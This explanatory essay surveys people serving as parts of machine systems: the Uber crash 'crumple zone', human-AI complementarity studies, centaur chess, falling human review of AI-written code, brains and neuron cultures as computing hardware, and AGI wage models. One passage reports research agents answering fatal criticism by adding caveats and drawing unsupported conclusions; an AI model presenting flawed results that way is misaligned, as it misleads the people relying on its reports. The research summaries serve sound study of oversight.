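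The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that almost never fails. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

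Vasquez was partly to blame because she neglected her one important task. She was a crumple zone because she bore a disproportionate share of the consequences. Engineers and managers had made several choices that left one tired person's attention as the last safeguard, but only she was prosecuted.

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks employers will create such jobs on purpose. Automation researchers call a person assisted by a machine a "centaur". In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), Doctorow describes the opposite, a person who serves as the machine's assistant. His example is a hospital that buys software to read X-rays. The hospital could keep all its radiologists and use the software for a second opinion, which would cost more and catch more tumours. Or it could dismiss most of them and have the rest approve the software's readings. Ten radiologists who each read 50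 scans in an eight-hour day have nearly ten minutes per scan. One radiologist approving all 500 has 58 seconds per scan. She signs every reading, including those that turn out to be wrong, without enough time to check them properly.

The best reply is that somebody ought to be answerable for a machine's mistakes. Otherwise the victims would be worse off, and companies would have even less reason to prevent the mistakes. Article 14 of the European AI Act requires human overseers for good reasons. But this argument supports putting responsibility on those who have control. A radiologist may fairly answer for her readings if she can set her own pace and refuse to sign, but if the hospital sets the pace, it should answer for what she misses at that speed.

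### Rights over one's own brain

Lawmakers have begun to protect the brain, mostly by treating information about it as especially private. Chile was first, amending its constitution in 2021 to say that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information it yields.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional amendment protecting brain activity in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that reads electrical activity through the scalp. The company stored his brain data in its cloud, and he could not export the records without a paid account. Emotiv said that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using it for research. The court ordered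 the company to delete his data and told the Chilean authorities to examine the device. It held that a customer's general acceptance of terms was not specific consent to research. That principle would apply well beyond headsets, because most people used as components of machine cognition agree to their conditions by ticking a box.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use in children. Its passages on the workplace are the most relevant to using people as parts, because an employer who can read a worker's attention comes close to treating her brain as equipment.

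*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial intelligence, repeats the Catholic teaching that body and soul form a single human nature, and describes human intelligence as essentially embodied. Someone who accepts this has a religious reason to reject mind uploading that doesn't depend on privacy, consent or who owns the server. The teaching gives less reason to object to an implant that restores a paralysed woman's speech, because the implant serves the body she has.

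Transhumanists reply that a ban also takes away a person's freedom over her own mind. In 2001 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford for many years, defended "morphological freedom", a right to change one's own body, along with a right to refuse changes that others want. Turner and Schneider note that transhumanists have always stressed that enhancement should be optional. A government that outlawed gradual replacement on the grounds that it kills people would also be imposing one answer to a question that philosophers have not settled. Chalmers reports that when a 2009 survey asked professional philosophers about teletransportation, which rebuilds a person from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards calling it survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

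This is a strong argument against forbidding adults to alter their own brains, but a weak one against regulating employers. Schneider fears that people will feel they must take implants to stay competitive at work or in college. For the same reason, Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict the joining of minds, though they doubt such restrictions would be effective if the advantages of joining were large. A rule against employers demanding implants or reading data from them would leave everyone free to buy Merge, but workers whose colleagues had all bought it would still be under pressure to do the same.

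## Whether a person improves a strong AI's answers

A hospital that keeps a radiologist to check its software assumes that she will catch some of the software's mistakes. She will also overrule it sometimes when it is right, but researchers can measure whether she helps on balance. A demanding standard is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many experiments have shown only that people do better with an AI than without one, mostly because the AI was better than they were. A person can achieve that by agreeing with whatever the AI suggests, but then there seems to be little reason to include her unless the law or ethics requires it.

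### Ninety right out of a hundred

Suppose an AI answers a hundred questions and indicates how sure it is of each answer. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 97.5 per cent of those right. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets 60 per cent of those right, so it scores 90 overall. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of question is clearly worse than the AI, but she may still be able to help:

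| Who decides | Right among the 80 confident cases | Right among the 20 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| The person decides the uncertain cases | 78 | 14 | 92 |
| She also overrides a tenth of the confident cases | 75.8 | 14 | 89.8 |
| A person who is right in 55 per cent of the uncertain cases decides those | 78 | 11 | 89 |

She gains two points on the uncertain cases. In the third row, she also overrides eight confident answers, and she chooses which ones to override no better than chance. The AI would have got 7.8 of those right on average and she gets 5.6, so she loses slightly more than she gained. She does more harm than good if she overrides more than about one confident answer in eleven.

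The person in the last row adds nothing by taking over the hard cases, but she could still be useful to somebody who knew which of her answers to believe. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two is right in 82 per cent of the hard cases, so a perfect judge of whom to trust would score 94.4. But if the better person, who is right 70 per cent of the time, errs only where the AI also errs, even a perfect judge could not score above 92. So a person helps most when her mistakes differ from the AI's and someone or something can tell whose answer to use.

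### Bears, boats and ovens

Experiments can show how different the mistakes are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, took 1,200 photographs of things like bears, boats and ovens and distorted each to four degrees. They asked 145 people to sort the images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs did the same task. For some images, nearly all the programs were wrong and none of the people were, while for others it was the reverse.

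Steyvers and colleagues model a person and a program as the same kind of classifier. Each gives every possible label a score that includes random noise. The right label tends to score higher than the others by an amount *a*, which measures how well that person or program can tell labels apart. The correlation ρ measures how closely the noise in two classifiers' scores is related, from 0 if it is unrelated to 1 if it is identical. The researchers estimated ρ at about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs.

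Write a_H for the person's strength and a_M for the machine's, with the noise scaled to 1. The best possible combination of the two then has strength r, where

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρa_Ha_M) / (1 − ρ²)

If both have a strength of 1, the pair has a strength of 1.20 when ρ is 0.4 but only 1.08 when ρ is 0.7. A program therefore gains more from a person than from a second program that is just as good. Rearranging the formula shows what the person adds to the machine alone:

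r² − a_M² = (a_H − ρa_M)² / (1 − ρ²)

A person adds nothing to the machine's answers when her strength is exactly ρ times the machine's, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.4, a person half as strong as the machine makes the pair only 0.6 per cent stronger than the machine alone. This is roughly how a human adviser becomes useless as machines improve, even if her errors remain just as different from theirs.

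Steyvers and colleagues used a different test, in which a person and a program together had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. With the correlations they used for their prediction, the formulas show that the mixed pair passes when the machine's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Within that range, even a program that was worse than a person could be a better partner for her than a second person.

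On the most distorted images, combining only the two partners' answers gave 63.6 per cent accuracy, while also using their confidence ratings gave 72.2 per cent. A statistical program combined the answers, and it had learned from cases with known answers how much weight to give each partner. But outside such experiments, the person usually decides how much weight to give the machine.

The programs in this experiment were also an older kind of image classifier. A language model that has learned from human writing may make more of the same mistakes people do, in which case a person would correct fewer of them.

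### Chess teams, 1998 to 2023

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess program and had an hour of thinking time per game. They drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov described the aim of playing with a computer as a synthesis of the best of man and machine.

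Seven years later, a large online "freestyle" tournament allowed teams to use any help they liked. Grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at "coaching" the programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players who used computers well could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly.

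One event is weak evidence for human-machine teams, though the tournament result became a favourite argument for them. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares 850 performances from the eight tournaments in that series, held from 2005 to 2008, with about as many by unaided programs of the same years. Regan evaluated the moves with a stronger program from August 2013. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched that program's top move, but they did not quite equal the programs when ranked by the average size of their errors. The teams were probably better in some respects, but by a smaller margin than the popular account suggests.

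By late 2013, the human contribution was in doubt. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), listed what a person could still do for a chess program:

- steer its search away from unpromising lines;
- notice where two programs disagreed and have both look again;
- tell it when to stop thinking and move;
- prepare a trap in the opening for a particular opponent's program.

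Cowen thought most of these would become harder to exploit as programs improved. Noticing disagreements might remain useful for longer, though the person would have to look deeper and deeper to find one that mattered. He also cited players on a computer chess forum who thought people no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, although the best teams had still been ahead at that length in about 2008. The players thought people still helped when they had a day for each move.

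In 2017, Kasparov still thought that a team with the right operator could beat the best computer. But in that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an unaided program finished first, and the best team that included a person came third.

People kept improving on computers' play longest in correspondence chess, where a game can take years and the rules allow computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win such games. In one, he reached a position that a 2014 opening book had analysed. The book and the programs of the time recommended castling because it kept White a pawn ahead, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he could win. A patient human could tell the two endgames apart, but the programs could not calculate far enough ahead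 to do so.

Edwards says that this changed within about two years, as programs began to evaluate positions with neural networks. He won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn. This gives a person very little opportunity to show that she improves the program's play, though it doesn't quite prove that she is useless, since two perfect teams would presumably also draw.

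In ordinary chess between human-computer teams, the last job left to the human was choosing which program to trust when the programs disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

Human help seems to have stopped improving a chess program's play around 2013 in ninety-minute games, and nearly a decade later in games with days per move. Other work may not follow the same timetable, because a chess program can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game immediately. A program that gives medical or legal advice gets much slower and less reliable feedback. Cowen nevertheless expected a similar decline for people who help computers read medical scans. He wrote that they might add real value for thirteen years, but take longer to do so each year, until one day they added nothing.

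### A hundred and six experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from many tasks other than chess. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, mostly of tasks in which people chose between fixed options.

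They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. On average, the combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. The combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

The average conceals a sharp division:

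| Comparisons | Combination against the better partner alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the division with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When they had to identify birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI can also better judge when to believe it.

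This makes the condition about trust hard to meet when it matters most. In more than 95 per cent of the comparisons, the person made the final decision, but as the AI improves, she becomes worse at judging when to overrule it. Showing her the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The confidence ratings in the experiment on distorted images may have helped more because a program, rather than a person, used them.

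Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task in advance and gave each partner the parts it did better. Their average result was positive (0.22), but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion. The collection also leaves out tasks that neither partner could do alone, and its results vary so widely that their average is a poor guide to any particular case. Nearly all the experiments predate the language models now in use.

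### Doctors, patients and forecasters

The results of later trials mostly match the meta-analysis when the person makes the final decision. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors difficult patient-management decisions. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. The trial therefore didn't show complementarity, though its result is milder than the claim on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that doctors with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

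People without medical training fared much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to read a description of an illness and say what might be wrong. Given the full description, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important symptoms and did not always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it.

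Results from breast cancer screening are more encouraging. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a trial of more than 105,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) had an AI score half the women's scans before any radiologist read them. Scans with high scores went to two radiologists, and the rest went to a single radiologist, who could also see the AI's marks. Clinics found 29 per cent more cancers in this half than in the other half, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. This is close to the second row of the worked example, in which the machine's score determines where human attention goes. But the trial had no group whose scans were read only by the AI, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

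In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested a system that searches the news and estimates the probability of future events. They report that it did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets, where traders, most of them presumably human, bet on what will happen. A weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market prices did better than the market alone, evidently because the two contained different mistakes. A formula set the weights, so nobody had to read the system's forecast and judge how much to trust it.

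Most trials in software measure whether programmers work faster with AI than without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as finding speed-ups of 21 to 56 per cent on isolated tasks, but a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced open-source developers. These figures don't show whether the programmers improved on what the AI would have written alone.

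### What researchers still do

It would be particularly important for people to remain useful in AI research, because it produces the systems that might replace them. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write.

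OpenAI measured its own product and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. The figure also doesn't show how many tasks would have failed if nobody had intervened. A researcher might step in because the agent was stuck, or because she had changed her mind about what she wanted. People at OpenAI already help each other less in at least one respect. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year because agents are good at fixing experiments, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

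Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents perform with little human involvement. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and additional computing power to investigate and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

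The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned to explore different approaches for about 42 hours but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

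The agents' main trouble was how they responded to criticism. They had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats to their claims when they needed to abandon the approach and start again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

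Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had their own ways of answering the question. No version of the experiment had a person advise the agent for an hour. Still, the experiment suggests that a person who used such an hour on the second day to say that the data were too thin to support any conclusion might have helped far more than one who checked every line of code.

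Many people who work with AI check the code it writes, and they are doing so less thoroughly. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before the change is added. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes.

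The total number of pull requests roughly tripled compared with early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This is the queue that Amdahl's law would lead one to expect. The company dealt with it mainly by giving the work to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
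| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged.

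As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that both measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught. In either case, the company gave up a good deal of human checking without any drop in quality that these measures could detect.

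Public AI projects show a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

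## Whether human brains are cheap computing hardware

A person who no longer improves a machine's answers might still be worth using if her brain did the same computing as a chip using less energy. The revised premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people for their computing power, depends on this. Power draw alone doesn't show which is more efficient. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a single AI chip can draw 700, but plausible estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of 10,000.

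### Twenty watts against seven hundred

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relied on most starts with synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate one signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

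Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which may be very hard to write. Physics sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second, but he warns that the science is far from settled.

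Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that many companies still rent, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision AI programs commonly use. On Carlsmith's central estimate, then, one chip matches one brain, and the brain uses a thirty-fifth of the power. Most of that advantage disappears once somebody has to feed the rest of the body, which uses about 100 watts over an ordinary day. Food also takes energy to grow, process, transport and cook. Heller and Keoleian, at the University of Michigan, estimated in 2000 that the American food system used 7.3 units of energy for every unit of food energy it supplied. At that rate a 100-watt person needs 730 watts, slightly more than the chip. (The chip needs cooling and the rest of a server, so call it a draw.)

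In money, the comparison depends on which of the chip's costs are included. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, which is a rough figure for bare subsistence. An H100's electricity costs $1.68 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chip at $2.50 an hour, a fairly ordinary price in recent years, costs $60 a day, because the rent also covers the chip itself, the building and the owner's profit.

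| Operations a second needed to match a brain | H100s needed | Electricity per day | Rent per day | A person's subsistence per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.02 | $0.60 | $3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $1.68 | $60 | $3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $168 | $6,000 | $3 |

If one chip matches one brain, the chip is cheaper than the person when only its electricity is counted, but the person is 20 times cheaper when the chip's full rent is counted. The two calculations disagree about which is cheaper for any estimate of the brain's computing speed between about 5 × 10¹³ and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a range that includes Carlsmith's central figure. Electricity is the right cost for somebody who already has an idle chip, while somebody deciding whether to get more chips should use the rent.

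The rent includes the cost of making the chip, so a fair comparison would also include the cost of raising the person. Eighteen years at $3 a day comes to $19,710, somewhat less than the price of a new H100. Spread over forty years of work, it adds $1.35 a day.

The brain has an advantage in memory. Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has all the memory it needs, though he notes that arithmetic is often not the real limit. Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so he had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. Storing that much in built-in memory would take about 125,000 H100s.

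### A brain comes with a person

These figures describe a computer that could replace a brain. We can infer very little from them about how much computing a brain could do for somebody else. A person asked to multiply 4,827 by 3,916 in her head may take several minutes or fail, although her brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations every second. It uses them for things like keeping her balance, following a conversation and recognising her mother's voice, and nobody can reassign them to multiplication.

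A chip's owner can load a new program in minutes and copy it onto a million other chips, whereas a person has to learn a skill through practice, and the next person has to start from the beginning. People also need sleep. If a person works eight hours a day, her $3 buys eight hours of attention instead of 24, at about 37 cents an hour. Her instructions have to reach her through her senses or an implant, and both are slow compared with a chip.

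Using a human brain as computing hardware means relying on a person, who gets bored and distracted and may object to the purpose of the work. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Emergents avoid these problems by infecting workers' brains, but they still need managers.

A machine using brains for cheap computing would therefore do best to use them for tasks they already do quickly and without instruction, most obviously recognising what is in a picture.

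### Soldiers, rats and a Tetris block

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a system that uses soldiers' brain signals to help them spot distant threats. Its press release *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) describes the results. A 120-megapixel camera watched a wide stretch of ground, and software picked out possible threats. A soldier then viewed the selected images at about ten a second, too fast to discuss them or press a button for each. She wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which recorded her brain's electrical activity through her scalp. When something in an image stood out, her brain produced a signal called the P300, sometimes without her being aware of what she had seen, and the computer marked that image.

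On their own, the camera and software raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the soldier cut this to five an hour, in tests with 2,304 target events an hour, and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets. DARPA says existing equipment missed at least 47 per cent of targets.

This is probably the best practical case for using a brain as a part. But DARPA was reporting on its own project, and it gave no results for a soldier who looked at the same images more slowly and pressed a button, so the release doesn't show how much the cap contributed. Later that month, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, beginning a decade of rapid progress in software that could do the soldier's task.

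In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) connected the brains of four rats through implanted electrodes. A computer recorded activity from the cortex of some rats and delivered it to others as small electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The researchers called the network a "Brainet" and proposed it as the core of an organic computer.

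In one test, Pais-Vieira and colleagues turned changes in temperature and air pressure into pulses and combined the rats' responses into a forecast of whether rain was becoming more or less likely. The rats were right about 41 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, so information did pass through several brains and come out in a usable form. But this is a very poor way to compute. If temperature and pressure can each go up or down, there are four possible combinations, and a programmer could list the best forecast for each in a four-row table.

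A companion experiment made more use of the connection. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had three monkeys jointly move a virtual arm in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled two of the dimensions, so two monkeys contributed to each one. With long training, their brain activity became more closely correlated. The task suited monkeys, but a single monkey can make the same movements with its own arm.

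*BrainNet*, an experiment published in 2019, linked three people's brains without surgery. Two "Senders" watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed to be rotated. A computer read each decision from the Sender's EEG and sent it over the internet to a "Receiver", who could not see the game. Magnetic pulses to the visual part of the Receiver's brain made the Receiver see a flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". The Receiver then made a choice, also read by EEG, and the Senders had a second round to correct it. Five groups of three people got 81 per cent of the blocks right on average.

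The researchers also made one Sender's messages unreliable, and Receivers learned which Sender to trust. But the brains mostly just relayed messages. Each Sender already knew the answer and could have said "rotate" aloud, and a program that could see the screen could have done the task without any people.

### Neurons that play Pong

Using neurons grown in a dish avoids having to employ a whole person. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, which describes a system called DishBrain. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the system's ethics, puts each culture at about a million cells, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells. A honeybee has roughly the same number of neurons.

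The cells sat on a grid of electrodes and played the video game Pong. Pulses to one region of the culture indicated where the ball was, and activity in another region moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Kagan's team reasoned that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their inputs more predictable, so the random stimulation would act as a sort of penalty. The cultures showed signs of learning within five minutes, while cultures without this feedback did not.

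An ordinary program can play Pong perfectly with one instruction, which is to move the paddle towards the ball. A fairer comparison is with software that also starts untrained. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a 2025 study with Kagan among its authors, compared the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The cultures did better when both were limited to the amount of play that fits into a short real-time session. But software can normally play thousands of games in the time that cells take to play a few. Cells may learn more from each game, but someone who only wants a Pong player has no reason to limit the software to so few games.

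In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a boxed system containing up to 800,000 human neurons, for about $35,000. The company says its built-in life support can keep the neurons alive for six months. In early 2026, a developer connected one to the shooting game *Doom*, and the cells did better than random play but much worse than a competent person. The developer used conventional machine learning to translate between the game and the cells, so it is hard to say how much of the skill came from the cells.

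Neural tissue currently loses its energy advantage outside the body. According to the company, a rack of 30 CL1s uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts. Per neuron, the CL1 uses about 160,000 times as much power as a brain, because its pumps, heaters and electronics are less efficient than the body they replace. Larger cultures might spread this overhead over more neurons, but they are difficult to grow without blood vessels to supply the cells in the middle.

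The Swiss company FinalSpark rents researchers remote access to organoids, small clumps of about 10,000 neurons grown from stem cells. A University of Bristol team used them to tell Braille letters apart. The team sent in pulses that represented a touch sensor's readings, and ordinary software classified the organoids' responses. Accuracy was 61 per cent with one organoid and 83 per cent with three together. But a lookup table of Braille's six-dot patterns would correctly identify every cleanly read letter.

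The more promising customers are those who need to study neurons themselves. In a 2025 experiment on Cortical Labs' game-playing system, Watmuff and colleagues tested three epilepsy drugs on overactive human neurons, and only carbamazepine improved the cells' play. No chip can replace the cells in a drug test, which is a good reason to keep small amounts of neural tissue in laboratories, but this is unrelated to whether neurons are cheap computing hardware.

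The DishBrain paper's title used the word "sentience", which Kagan's team defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Balci and colleagues, a group of some thirty researchers, objected in the same journal in 2023 that most people take the word to mean the capacity to feel. By the DishBrain definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat might be sentient. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, a paper on consciousness in neural cultures, cites work in which organoids produced electrical activity similar to an EEG. That is weak evidence of experience, since people under general anaesthetic produce EEG activity too. The Pong cultures had no body, no pain receptors and little of a brain's structure, so they probably felt nothing. It would be harder to rule out feeling in larger and better organised tissue, which anyone hoping to compute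 with neurons would need.

### Worse at everything and still trading

Brains make poor general-purpose hardware, but economists have a different argument for expecting machines, or their owners, to keep paying people. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why a country might import goods that it could make more easily than the seller. The argument rests on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up less other work to do a job.

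Suppose an AI system can write 20 reports or check 60 forms in an hour, while a person can write one report or check 20 forms. The AI is better at both. But in the time each takes to write a report, the AI could check only three forms, while the person could check 20. If the person checks 100 forms in exchange for ten reports, she works five hours for reports that would have taken her ten hours to write. The AI gets 100 forms checked for half an hour of writing, in which it could have checked only 30 itself.

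The AI's owner gains from the exchange because the AI's hours are limited. If he can rent another AI for $2.50 an hour, having it check 100 forms costs him $4.17. She takes five hours to check that many, so he won't pay her more than 83 cents an hour. If the rental price falls to 25 cents, his limit falls to about 8 cents an hour. She still has the comparative advantage in forms, and both sides still gain from trading, but she now earns at most 67 cents for an eight-hour day, which doesn't buy enough food.

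The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy on this point. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of computing. For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is computing, and α is the computing needed to reproduce one unit of human work. The amount of computing available grows without limit.

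Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality may be supplementary. He shows that computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one essential job, everything else would expand while that job stood still, so moving computing into it would be profitable. People can keep doing the job alongside the machines, but their labor no longer limits how much gets done.

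A worker's wage then can't exceed A × α, the value of the computing that could replace her, where A is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. Workers who compete directly with AI earn exactly that much. Those in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less, because somebody would automate the job if their pay reached the limit. Wages remain above zero but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

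The share shrinks because the world's computing power could grow far beyond that of all human brains. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations a second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ per brain, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times as much. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, more than 10²⁹ times the total for those brains.

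### The price of an agent's hour

The ceiling on pay depends on what AI labour costs, which is hard to establish. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated it in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart of how agents performed on software tasks. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human programmer.

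The AI models became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, which was tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it still failed half the time. Ord suspects the chart overstated OpenAI's costs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

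Counting an AI agent's calls to its model gives a rough cost range for 2026. An hour's worth of human work might take 50 to 120 calls at 2 to 55 cents each, for a total of $1 to $66, excluding the cost of failures and checking.

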